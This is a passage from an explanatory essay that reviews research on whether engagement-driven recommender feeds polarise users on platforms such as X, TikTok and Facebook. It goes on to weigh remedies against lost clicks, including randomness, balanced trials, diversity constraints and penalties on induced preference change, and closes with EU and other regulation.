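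People also influenced each other differently in the political survey than they do in the news app. Survey participants learned which party agreed with a statement but read no arguments for or against it, whereas the app's readers see arguments in the headlines but not how many others clicked. A platform that displays likes beside its recommendations shows people both the arguments and other users' reactions, and neither kind of experiment measures the combined effect.

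These experiments also did not track people's views on an issue afterwards. A download records a choice of song, not an opinion on an issue, and a Democrat who agreed with a statement printed in blue may have been expressing party loyalty or may have forgotten the statement by the next day. In the two-position model, the feed can move a reader's opinion far enough to reverse their clicks only if the effect of each headline lasts at least until the next one arrives.

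## Do engagement-driven feeds polarise users on real platforms?

On a social media platform, the loop has three links. A user's clicks change what the recommender selects, the selection changes the user's opinion, and the new opinion changes what the user clicks on next. Most researchers have tested these links one at a time. They have also measured different outcomes: what people see, what they think about an issue, and how hostile they feel towards the other side.

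Real platforms learn from more than clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposts, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

### Do clicks change what people see?

Fake accounts give the clearest evidence because researchers can control everything they watch. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up new TikTok accounts every week for 27 weeks. Most accounts spent one day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever the app recommended. Over 323 successful runs, the accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. One day of partisan viewing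 was enough for TikTok to recommend more videos favouring that side than it recommended to accounts with no history.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Views, likes and follower counts could not explain these differences, but the training videos might, since most of the Democratic channels belonged to officeholders and the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. In the two-position model, by contrast, the two sides are symmetric.

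Political videos surged after the training day and then became less frequent, though they stayed more common than in the untrained accounts. In the two-position model, a position keeps its lead because the reader clicks on it more often. These accounts had no preferences and kept watching, which may be one reason for the decline. A real partisan who skipped the other side's videos might have kept the feed one-sided for longer. The audit is also the closest thing to a test of early clicks on a real platform, although 400 partisan videos are much more than a few chance clicks.

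A recommender can learn political leanings without labels showing which side each post is on. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, trained one only on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. Its internal representation of these users reflected their positions from left to right.

Audits of real Twitter accounts show that engagement also selects for hostile and emotional posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users rated both sets. The algorithm's choices were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. *Crowdsourced audit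 of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) likewise found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets, as well as tweets from friends in the user's own community.

Users rated the political tweets picked by Twitter's engagement algorithm 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed when asked whether they wanted to see more like them. But when Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by these answers, the new feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which made it more of a filter bubble than Twitter's engagement ranking.

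Something similar may hold on YouTube. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) describes a study that used automated accounts, which first copied real users' histories. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, concluded that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically watch. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon became more moderate too. That resembles a recommender with a short memory more than the news app, where old clicks never lose weight.

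### Do feeds change opinions on issues?

The most informative experiment on issue opinions took place on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed hid some of these posts, reordered the rest and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

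The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. For issue opinions, a positive number means a more conservative view.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of and engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
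| All issue opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and hostility, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. A shortage of participants does not explain the lack of effect from switching it off, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

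Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people on X keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. Those who switched the algorithm on started to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds had a 9-percentage-point higher share of posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The two-position model doesn't include followed accounts, so the model's reader would return to the coin-flip opinion within a dozen or so headlines if the app stopped learning.

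This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred persistence by comparing different people. Those who had started on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

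X's algorithm persuaded some users but did not clearly polarise them. It raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and Independents, which looks more like a pooled feed with a conservative slant than separate feeds that reinforce each group's views. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, while those of Republicans and Independents became more conservative. That would widen the gap between the parties, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

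The mix of opinions in the feed changed little. Conservative posts made up 31% of political posts in the chronological feed and 34% in the algorithmic one. With equal weights on prejudice and headlines, the two-position model predicts that this change would shift opinions by about 0.03, or 0.05 standard deviations in an evenly spread population. The measured effect was 0.12 standard deviations, more than twice as large, although its margin of error (0.04 to 0.21) just includes the prediction. The change in who was posting may also have mattered, since the share of posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11% and the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%.

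### Half an hour on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of these, participants watched an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Two of the four videos in a balanced list took the same side as the one just watched, compared with three of the four in a slanted list. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes watching.

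The slanted lists changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Significant shifts appeared in only two comparisons, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who started with a conservative video by 0.05. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. This sequence moved their opinions no further than one that stayed equally extreme throughout.

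These results show that half an hour of slanted recommendations has at most a small average effect on views about these issues, but the test was weaker than it looks. If participants chose at random, a slanted list would raise the share of same-side videos among their four choices from 50% to about 62%, an increase of only about half a video per person.

With slanted lists and random choices, moderates who started with a liberal video would watch about two more liberal videos in total than those who started with a conservative one. In each study, Liu and colleagues found that the first video's effects were two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations they could reliably detect. They take this as evidence that they would have noticed if the recommendations had mattered. But if every video is equally persuasive, the half a video that the recommendations add should have about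 a quarter of the effect of two, which would be too small to detect reliably. The experiments are therefore compatible with recommendations that persuade people in proportion to what they add to a session.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

The most often cited null results come from the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change real feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, though they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes over a period of up to three months.

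Other teams in the project changed the content instead. One cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, according to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). Users saw a wider range of sources and less incivility, but their political attitudes did not change. Another team limited reshared posts and also found no detectable effect on opinions. A further study from the project, published in July 2026, removed sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods. This had no measurable effect on anyone's beliefs, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Most users had rarely seen such sources, so there was little to remove.

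After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not taken these changes into account in the chronological-feed experiment. Bagchi's team showed that the changes had reduced misinformation in the control group, which still used the algorithmic feed, so readers could have overestimated how well Facebook's usual algorithm limited misinformation. *Science* published the critique with an editorial and a response from the original researchers, according to Courthouse News.

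For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm, which limits what their null result on opinions can prove. The critique is about exposure, however, so it does not show that the usual algorithm would have polarised anyone.

### Do feeds make people more hostile?

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. *Science* published the final version in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts in their feeds expressing several kinds of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. For one week during the 2024 election campaign,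 the extension moved them lower in some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Three-quarters of the 1,256 participants noticed no change in their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

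A larger experiment found an effect of similar size. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. A broader index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Hostility was one of ten main outcomes, so the result would be less convincing without the earlier experiment.

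These findings seem to conflict with those of Gauthier and colleagues and the Meta teams, who found no effect on hostility. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing the political slant of what people see often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. Switching to a chronological feed also changes several things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but added political content, and the two changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%.

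Their experiment shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but not that engagement ranking does so, which would also require the ranking to favour such posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking did favour them, and that the posts it selected made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side immediately after reading them. Piccardi and colleagues, however, found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Both findings could hold if the ranking responded to behaviour such as lingering on a post, but neither team tested this.

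Immediate reactions may also fade. In the reranking experiment, extra hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion.

### Do changed opinions change later clicks?

This is the least tested part of the loop, although lock-in depends on it. Experiments by Liu and colleagues include a small test. When moderates received balanced lists, starting with a conservative video made them no more or less likely to choose liberal videos afterwards. It did affect their choices from slanted lists, but those lists also contained fewer liberal videos. One video was not enough to change what people picked from a balanced list, whereas in the two-position model with the running example's weights, a single headline would change the probability of a click by several percentage points.

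There is some evidence that changes in opinion affect what people engage with. Stray and colleagues cite related experiments in which people who had become less polarised went on to like and share less polarising content. On X, people followed more conservative accounts after seven weeks of the algorithmic feed. But they could have followed an activist without changing their opinions, either because the posts were entertaining or because the algorithm had made them aware of that person.

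Researchers could separate these explanations by changing people's feeds for several months, restoring the original feeds, and then showing everyone the same posts. If the two groups still clicked on different things, the difference would have to come from the people. Stray and colleagues already have much of the necessary data. They surveyed participants and recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million actions such as likes and shares.

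The table shows which links the main studies tested.

| Study | Length | Clicks change the selection | The selection changes opinion | Opinion changes later clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One week per account | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to six months | Not tested | Small fall in hostility | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | Not tested | Issue opinions yes, hostility no | Unclear: new accounts followed |
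| Milli and colleagues | One survey | Yes: more partisan and hostile tweets | Immediate reactions only | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes | Built into the design | Little or no effect on issues | No effect from one video |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week | Not tested | About 2 degrees of warmth | Not tested |
| Guess and colleagues | Up to three months | Not tested | None detected | Not tested |

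### Why are the measured effects so small?

The main objection to blaming feeds for polarisation is that large changes in what people see have produced little or no change in what they think. In the two-position model, the recommender moves a neutral reader by 0.45, or about 0.78 standard deviations in an evenly spread population. The largest overall shift in issue opinions on X was 0.12. If feeds were a major cause of polarisation, we would expect experiments with thousands of people to find larger shifts.

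A small average shift can come from large shifts in a few users. An average of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that 3% of users moved by a whole standard deviation while the rest did not move. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out a small, highly susceptible group, although they found no sign that effects varied with age, education, political interest or YouTube use. Opposite shifts can also cancel out in an average, so researchers have to analyse the two sides separately, as Liu and colleagues did.

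#### Were the experiments too short?

Real users spend years on these platforms, so an experiment lasting a week or two may catch only the start of a slow change. Researchers can test this with longer experiments, and the results so far do not suggest that effects on hostility keep building up. Suppose a new feed gradually moves people towards a new level of hostility, covering about 63% of the distance in the first year. It would cover about 2% in one week and 39% in six months, so a six-month experiment should find an effect about twenty times as large as a one-week experiment. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of about 2 degrees after a week, while Stray and colleagues found 1.5 degrees after several months.

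The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different rankings and slightly different measures of warmth. The longer experiment also did not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and received only 3,739 responses to its final survey. A better test would keep the same ranking throughout and survey people after a week, a month and a year. No comparable six-month result exists for opinions on issues, so slow persuasion remains more plausible for those opinions than for warmth.

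#### Had users already changed?

People who have used an algorithmic feed for years may already have shifted their opinions as far as the feed can shift them. Further exposure would then have little effect, and turning the algorithm off might not reverse the shift. The results from X fit this explanation well. The same explanation could account for the null results at Meta, where researchers turned off the algorithm for people who were already used to it.

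The clearest test would randomly assign feeds to people who have just joined a platform. Researchers could also switch the algorithm on for users of a chronological feed and then switch it off for half of them. If the effect disappeared in that half, long histories would be a poor explanation for the null results. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on the quarter of users who had avoided the algorithmic feed, who may react to it differently from other users.

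#### Had algorithms already shaped the control group?

An experiment can only measure the difference between its two groups. Temporary changes to Meta's algorithm altered that difference, and Bagchi and colleagues could detect this from records of what users saw. Platforms can change their algorithms at any time without telling outside researchers, so keeping such records for the control group is an obvious precaution.

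Ranking algorithms also influence what appears in a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that users choose whom to follow partly from what the ranking has shown them, and that people may learn to write the kind of posts it promotes. Both would make the two feeds more alike and the measured effect smaller. Randomising new users would address the ranking's influence on whom they follow, but not its influence on what everyone else posts.

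Asking people to leave a platform gives a sharper contrast, but the results are mixed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election had no measurable effect on polarisation. People who leave lose their friends' posts and the news along with the ranking, so these experiments cannot isolate the ranking's effect.

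#### Do experiments miss effects on whole populations?

When researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends, favourite politicians and newspapers carry on as before, so the experiment can understate the algorithm's total effect. Suppose an algorithm directly shifts everyone's opinion by 0.10, and people also adopt half of the average shift among their friends. If everyone uses the algorithm, opinions shift by 0.20, half of it through friends. If an experiment takes one person off the algorithm, that person loses the direct 0.10 but still gets the other 0.10 from friends. The researchers would report an effect of 0.10, half the true total.

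Stray and colleagues expect changes to a whole platform to have larger effects than their experiment did, partly because creators would adapt to what the new ranking rewarded. The direction of those effects is uncertain, however. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, creators who followed their audiences made polarisation worse under some rankings and left variety intact under others.

A platform that cooperated could test for effects that spread through friends. It could change the feeds of entire friendship groups or towns, leave others as they were, and compare the results with those from changing one person's feed at a time. Effects on creators are much harder to test, because a politician or national newspaper writes for the whole country and has little reason to change tone when only a few towns have a different feed. Comparing countries where a platform introduced a new ranking at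 different times might help, but opinions in those countries would also be changing for other reasons.

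## What would prevent the lock-in, and what would it cost?

A company might want to prevent two effects of a learning recommender. An early fluke can settle the feed on the side a reader likes less, and even a feed on the reader's own side moves their opinion further than a balanced one would. Some remedies correct only the first effect, and these tend to be much cheaper.

### Adding randomness

The simplest remedy is to raise the exploration rate, ε. This shrinks the opinion distortion, which is the gap between the reader's long-run opinion and the coin-flip result, and equals γ × (1 − 2ε) / (α + γ).

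To find the cost, suppose the reader's own side (+1) leads. Averaging the click probabilities over the friendly headlines (a share 1 − ε) and the hostile ones (a share ε) gives:

click-through rate = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε) × opinion

With coin flips, the last term is zero and the rate is 1/2, so the last term is the company's gain from learning. If −1 leads, the formula is the same except that the last term is subtracted.

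Rossi and colleagues tested this trade-off on a reader with α = 0.20, β = 0.70, γ = 0.10 and a prejudice of 0.33, whose opinion would settle at 0.22 with a coin-flip feed. They simulated 17 exploration rates between 0.001 and 0.5, with 100 runs of 5,000 headlines at each rate. The results fit the formulas well. The table applies the formulas to the same reader.

| ε | Distortion | Opinion if +1 leads | Gain if +1 leads | Opinion if −1 leads | Gain if −1 leads |
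|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.52 | 0.234 | −0.08 | 0.036 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | +0.49 | 0.195 | −0.05 | 0.019 |
| 0.17 | 0.22 | +0.44 | 0.145 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.42 | 0.126 | +0.02 | −0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.22 | 0 | +0.22 | 0 |

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the distortion by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20. It also cuts the gain on the reader's own side by almost half, from 0.234 to 0.126, or 108 fewer clicks per thousand headlines.

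The hostile feed can't last at ε = 0.20. The hostile side can keep its lead only if the reader's opinion turns negative. The gain when −1 leads is −1/2 × (1 − 2ε) × opinion, which is positive exactly when that opinion is negative. A feed on the wrong side can therefore sustain itself only if it gets more clicks than coin flips would. For this reader, it stops doing so at ε = 0.17.

Among readers who lean towards one side, the clicks gained from those who escape the wrong feed are unlikely to make up for the clicks lost from those who were already in the right one. A reader who escapes the wrong feed goes from 536 clicks per thousand headlines to 626, while a reader who was already in the right feed goes from 734 to 626. The company breaks even only if about 55% of these readers were stuck in the wrong feed before the change. That is implausible, since the feed should settle on a reader's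 own side at least half the time.

Combining the two formulas removes ε altogether. For this reader:

gain = 0.33 × distortion + 1.5 × distortion²

The distortion counts as negative if −1 leads. By changing ε, the company can only move along this curve, so it cannot reduce the distortion on the reader's own side without losing clicks. The first reductions also lose the most clicks. Reducing the distortion from 0.30 to 0.20 loses 108 clicks per thousand, while reducing it from 0.10 to zero loses only 48.

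More impressionable readers need much more randomness. The reader in the running example (α = γ = 0.15, prejudice 0.30) can get stuck in the hostile feed unless the exploration rate ε is above 0.35. At that level, the click-through rate in the friendly feed falls from 77% to about 55%, so learning from clicks would bring little benefit. For a reader with no prejudice, more randomness makes the lock-in milder, but either majority can still last at any exploration rate below 0.5.

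### Giving the other side a proper trial

Concentrating the randomness at the start loses fewer clicks. Suppose the app shows the reader with a prejudice of 0.33 an even mix for the first 100 headlines before it begins to favour either side. The reader's opinion stays around 0.22, so they click on about 61% of friendly headlines and 39% of hostile ones. By the model's equations, the hostile side would be ahead at the end of this trial only about once in 80 times. The trial loses 23 clicks once, whereas keeping ε at 0.20 loses 108 clicks per thousand headlines for as long as it stays there.

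Scattering single friendly headlines through a hostile feed doesn't help a reader who is already stuck, because the reader's clicks reflect the opinion that the feed has produced. The app would have to show a long block of friendly headlines, ignore clicks on the first ten or so while the reader's opinion adjusts, and count the clicks on the next fifty. It would then do the same with hostile headlines and compare the two new counts, leaving out the old ones.

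In these blocks, the reader clicks on 78% of friendly headlines and 56% of hostile ones. The difference, 0.22, is exactly the reader's opinion under a coin-flip feed. This equality holds for any weights, so the comparison recovers the reader's original leaning even after months in the wrong feed. With fifty counted headlines in each block, the comparison would pick the wrong side less than 1% of the time. A recommender that forgets old clicks gets a similar result, but only after a lucky streak.

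If a reader was in the right feed all along, the hostile block reduces their clicks by about 13. It also moves their opinion from 0.52 to about −0.11 and back, which some readers would resent if they found out. Both kinds of trial make sure that the feed amplifies the reader's own leaning instead of a fluke, but neither reduces the distortion.

### Changing what the recommender can show

Repeated showings drive the drift in Jiang and colleagues' model, so their remedy is to limit how many times each item is shown. That requires a steady supply of new items. The pool must grow at least in proportion to time, or the recommender will eventually run out and have to repeat some item indefinitely.

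The test ran for 10,000 steps, with five items shown at each. When the pool of items grew with the square root of time, random recommendations stopped the drift and UCB very nearly stopped it, because UCB always tries unseen items first. Thompson sampling needed five new items per step to stop it. The two oracles drove the user's interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

The new articles that news sites publish all the time don't provide this remedy in the two-position model, because the app counts clicks by position. A thousand new articles in favour of the congestion charge all add to the same count, so the lock-in continues.

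De Pasquale and colleagues simulated a recommender with a diversity setting, ε. Users have opinions from 0 to 1 and normally get content at whichever end they lean towards, but with probability ε the recommender picks something at random from the whole range. Across 200 simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, raising ε reduced both polarisation and engagement.

A setting of 0.2 has a milder effect than it might seem. Random content averages 0.5, so a user who leans upwards still gets content averaging 0.9. These users have no prejudice to counter that content, so their long-run opinion is also about 0.9 unless chance moves it across the middle. The direction of the trade-off is more reliable than its size, because the simplified measure of engagement multiplies opinion by position. A committed opponent at 0 who sees only matching content therefore counts as completely unengaged.

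De Pasquale and colleagues call random diversity crude and prefer to choose the opposing items carefully. They weight each place in a list by how likely the user is to notice it, and the recommender looks for the most relevant list in which every viewpoint gets at least a minimum total weight. Suppose a supporter of the charge clicks on 76% of friendly articles and 24% of hostile ones, but on 40% of hostile ones by a favourite columnist. If a fifth of the feed must be hostile, picking the hostile articles at random gives a click-through rate of 66%, and picking the columnist's gives 69%. If both kinds of hostile article are equally persuasive, the company does better than the trade-off curve allows, because it gets more clicks from the same mix of positions. A minimum share may not prevent polarisation if creators adapt and people's opinions move away from content they dislike, as in the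 model by Lin and colleagues.

### Penalising the effect on opinions

Instead of setting the mix of articles, a company could design the recommender to avoid certain effects on its users. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a controller that maximises clicks minus a penalty for extreme opinions. It estimates each user's opinion from recent clicks and works out how the effect of a recommendation to one person spreads to others. Then it shifts everyone's recommendations slightly to improve the total. It can recommend moderate content as well as the two extremes.

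They tested it on 15 simulated users, over 25,000 steps and 50 trials. Compared with a version that ignored connections between users, it reduced the polarisation penalty by about 9.3% and raised engagement by about 1.3%. It also beat the recommender from the two-position model on both measures. But seven of the 15 users preferred content close to their own opinion, so moderate recommendations could keep them clicking. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect a larger loss of engagement if all users prefer extreme content.

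The controller also needs extensive training before it can start. It learns from 500 trials, in each of which users see 100 recommendations at a fixed position and then report their opinions. That is 50,000 recommendations per user, which would take 137 years at one headline a day. Its penalty also applies only to opinions beyond ±0.5, so it would not penalise a feed that moved a mild supporter from 0.30 to −0.30.

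The size of a penalty matters as much as its form. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, studied a recommender that earns a reward for matching opinions and pays penalties for polarisation, for moving people away from where they would be without it, and for strong recommendations. A stripped-down version with one user shows the danger. Let x be the user's opinion, u the position recommended, w the reward for engagement, p the penalty on extreme opinions and r the penalty on strong recommendations. The recommender tries to minimise:

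p × x² − w × x × u + r × u²

The best choice at any moment is u = w × x / (2r), which leaves a cost of (p − w²/(4r)) × x². If p is smaller than w²/(4r), this cost is negative and falls further as the opinion becomes more extreme, so extreme opinions improve the recommender's results despite the penalty. Doubling the reward for engagement, w, quadruples the penalty needed to prevent this. Mariano and Frasca show that when penalties are too weak, the optimal recommendations can let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no optimal recommendations.

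### Penalising induced change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that is penalised for changing users' preferences. The recommender first learns from past records how users' preferences respond to what they see. It then scores its choices by how much they would appeal to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations. The last two scores fall if the recommender has changed what the user likes.

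They compared recommenders that maximise the next reward with ones that plan ahead, using simulated users. A higher number is better in every column.

| Recommender | Appeal to current self | Appeal to initial self | Appeal to self under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Next reward only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
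| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that plans ahead drives users towards preferences that make them easier to predict. Judged by their original preferences, users get nothing from what they end up choosing. The penalty prevents most of this but reduces engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. But De Pasquale and colleagues describe recommenders that plan ahead as still largely experimental. The penalised recommender gets about 8% less engagement than one that considers only the next reward.

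Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. This makes it a good test of whether the penalty works, but a poor guide to how much manipulation happens on real platforms. The method also depends on a correct account of how preferences lead to choices. In the news app, that account would have to tell apart a reader who likes hostile articles and one who opens them in anger.

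Live tests of such penalties are scarce. In 2021, Facebook reported one in which a large video recommender ranked videos with borderline nudity lower, but only for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%. So a correction doesn't have to reduce engagement if the recommender has been showing people things they don't want. However, the test did not involve opinions, and a partisan who keeps opening partisan articles may want to see them.

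### Following friends or the opposing camp

Schüepp and colleagues' recommender looks for content close to the average opinion of everyone within a chosen number of links from the user in a social network. They simulated it with 600 users and 50 creators. At zero links, where the recommender matches only the user's own opinion, opinions formed distinct clusters around the creators. At three links, the clusters largely dissolved and users still got content fairly close to their own views, but at six links satisfaction fell a lot. They also ran it on the connections of 4,039 real Facebook users, but with invented opinions.

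Recommending content close to the average opinion in a user's network breaks up clusters only if the network includes people who disagree. A supporter of the congestion charge whose friends and friends' friends all support it would still see mostly content in favour of it.

Another approach ranks items by approval across camps. X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. A news app could score each article by its click rate in whichever camp clicks on it less.

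That isn't enough by itself, according to the two-position model's equations. Suppose equal camps at +0.60 and −0.60 share one feed, with the running example's weights. Articles for and against the charge each score 20%. But if chance puts +1 ahead for a while, the camps move to +0.75 and +0.15. Articles for the charge then score 58% and articles against it 13%, and the feed locks in.

Adding neutral articles can prevent the lock-in, depending on why people click. If they click on what is close to their own opinion, a neutral article scores 62% even after +1 has taken the lead, so it overtakes +1. The neutral feed gets clicks on about 83% of headlines, almost as many as the 84% from separate one-sided feeds. But if people click on whatever takes their side, a neutral article scores only 50%. An early lead for +1 can then last, and a neutral feed would lose the company 34 clicks in every hundred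 headlines.

### Which opinion should a correction aim for?

Every remedy that reduces distortion also steers the reader. A reader who would have ended up at 0.52 ends up at 0.42 because an engineer changed ε, and a supporter of the charge could fairly ask who authorised that. Leaving the app alone doesn't avoid the problem, since it was already moving the reader by 0.30. The company has to judge the result against some baseline, and the judgement depends heavily on which one it chooses.

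For the reader with a prejudice of 0.33, the table shows the feed that would achieve each of several reasonable-sounding aims.

| Aim | Friendly headlines | Long-run opinion | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the clicks (ε = 0.05) | 95% | 0.52 | 73% |
| Reflect what journalists wrote, if 70% of articles favour the charge | 70% | 0.35 | 57% |
| Leave the reader's opinion where it began | 66.5% | 0.33 | 55% |
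| Give both sides equal time | 50% | 0.22 | 50% |
| Make the reader neutral | 17% | 0 | 50% |

If a penalty on extreme opinions were all that counted, the app would show a mild supporter mostly hostile articles (last row). Equal time moves every reader towards the middle and treats a well-supported claim and a false one alike, although it sounds fairer. Using the initial opinion as the baseline respects the reader's starting point, but Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. People are supposed to change their minds when they learn something. Carroll and colleagues prefer to combine several baselines, and regard random recommendations only as a stand-in for a person who can see all the content and control their own development.

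None of these baselines is neutral, but some are easier to defend. A published rule that treats both positions alike gives readers less reason to suspect the company of taking sides. Readers could also choose the mix themselves. A target opinion that the company sets in private is harder to defend, because readers can neither see it nor choose it.

Preventing flukes requires less justification. A balanced trial at the start rests on the principle that two people with the same views shouldn't end up with opposite feeds because one of them happened to tap on a headline. A company could adopt that principle without deciding how strongly anyone should feel about road charges.

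### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders mainly through choice and disclosure. Under Article 38, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. They must also explain the main criteria behind their rankings, and assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. A local news app would be far too small to fall under Article 38.

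Offering a non-profiled feed helps only if people can find it and keep it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had been returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one, and the court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice.

The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the ranking of posts. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover risks from its recommender. In February it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Act by being addictive. The Commission also scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act in its 2026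 work programme, after a consultation that covered addictive design and unfair personalisation.

Other governments have also targeted personalisation. Since 2022, China has required recommendation services to let users switch it off. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds based on a minor's own data unless a parent consents.

These rules don't deal with lock-in directly. Switching off X's algorithm had no significant effect on the opinions of people who were used to it. A feed without profiling can still learn from everyone's combined clicks, so one side can still gain a lasting majority in it.

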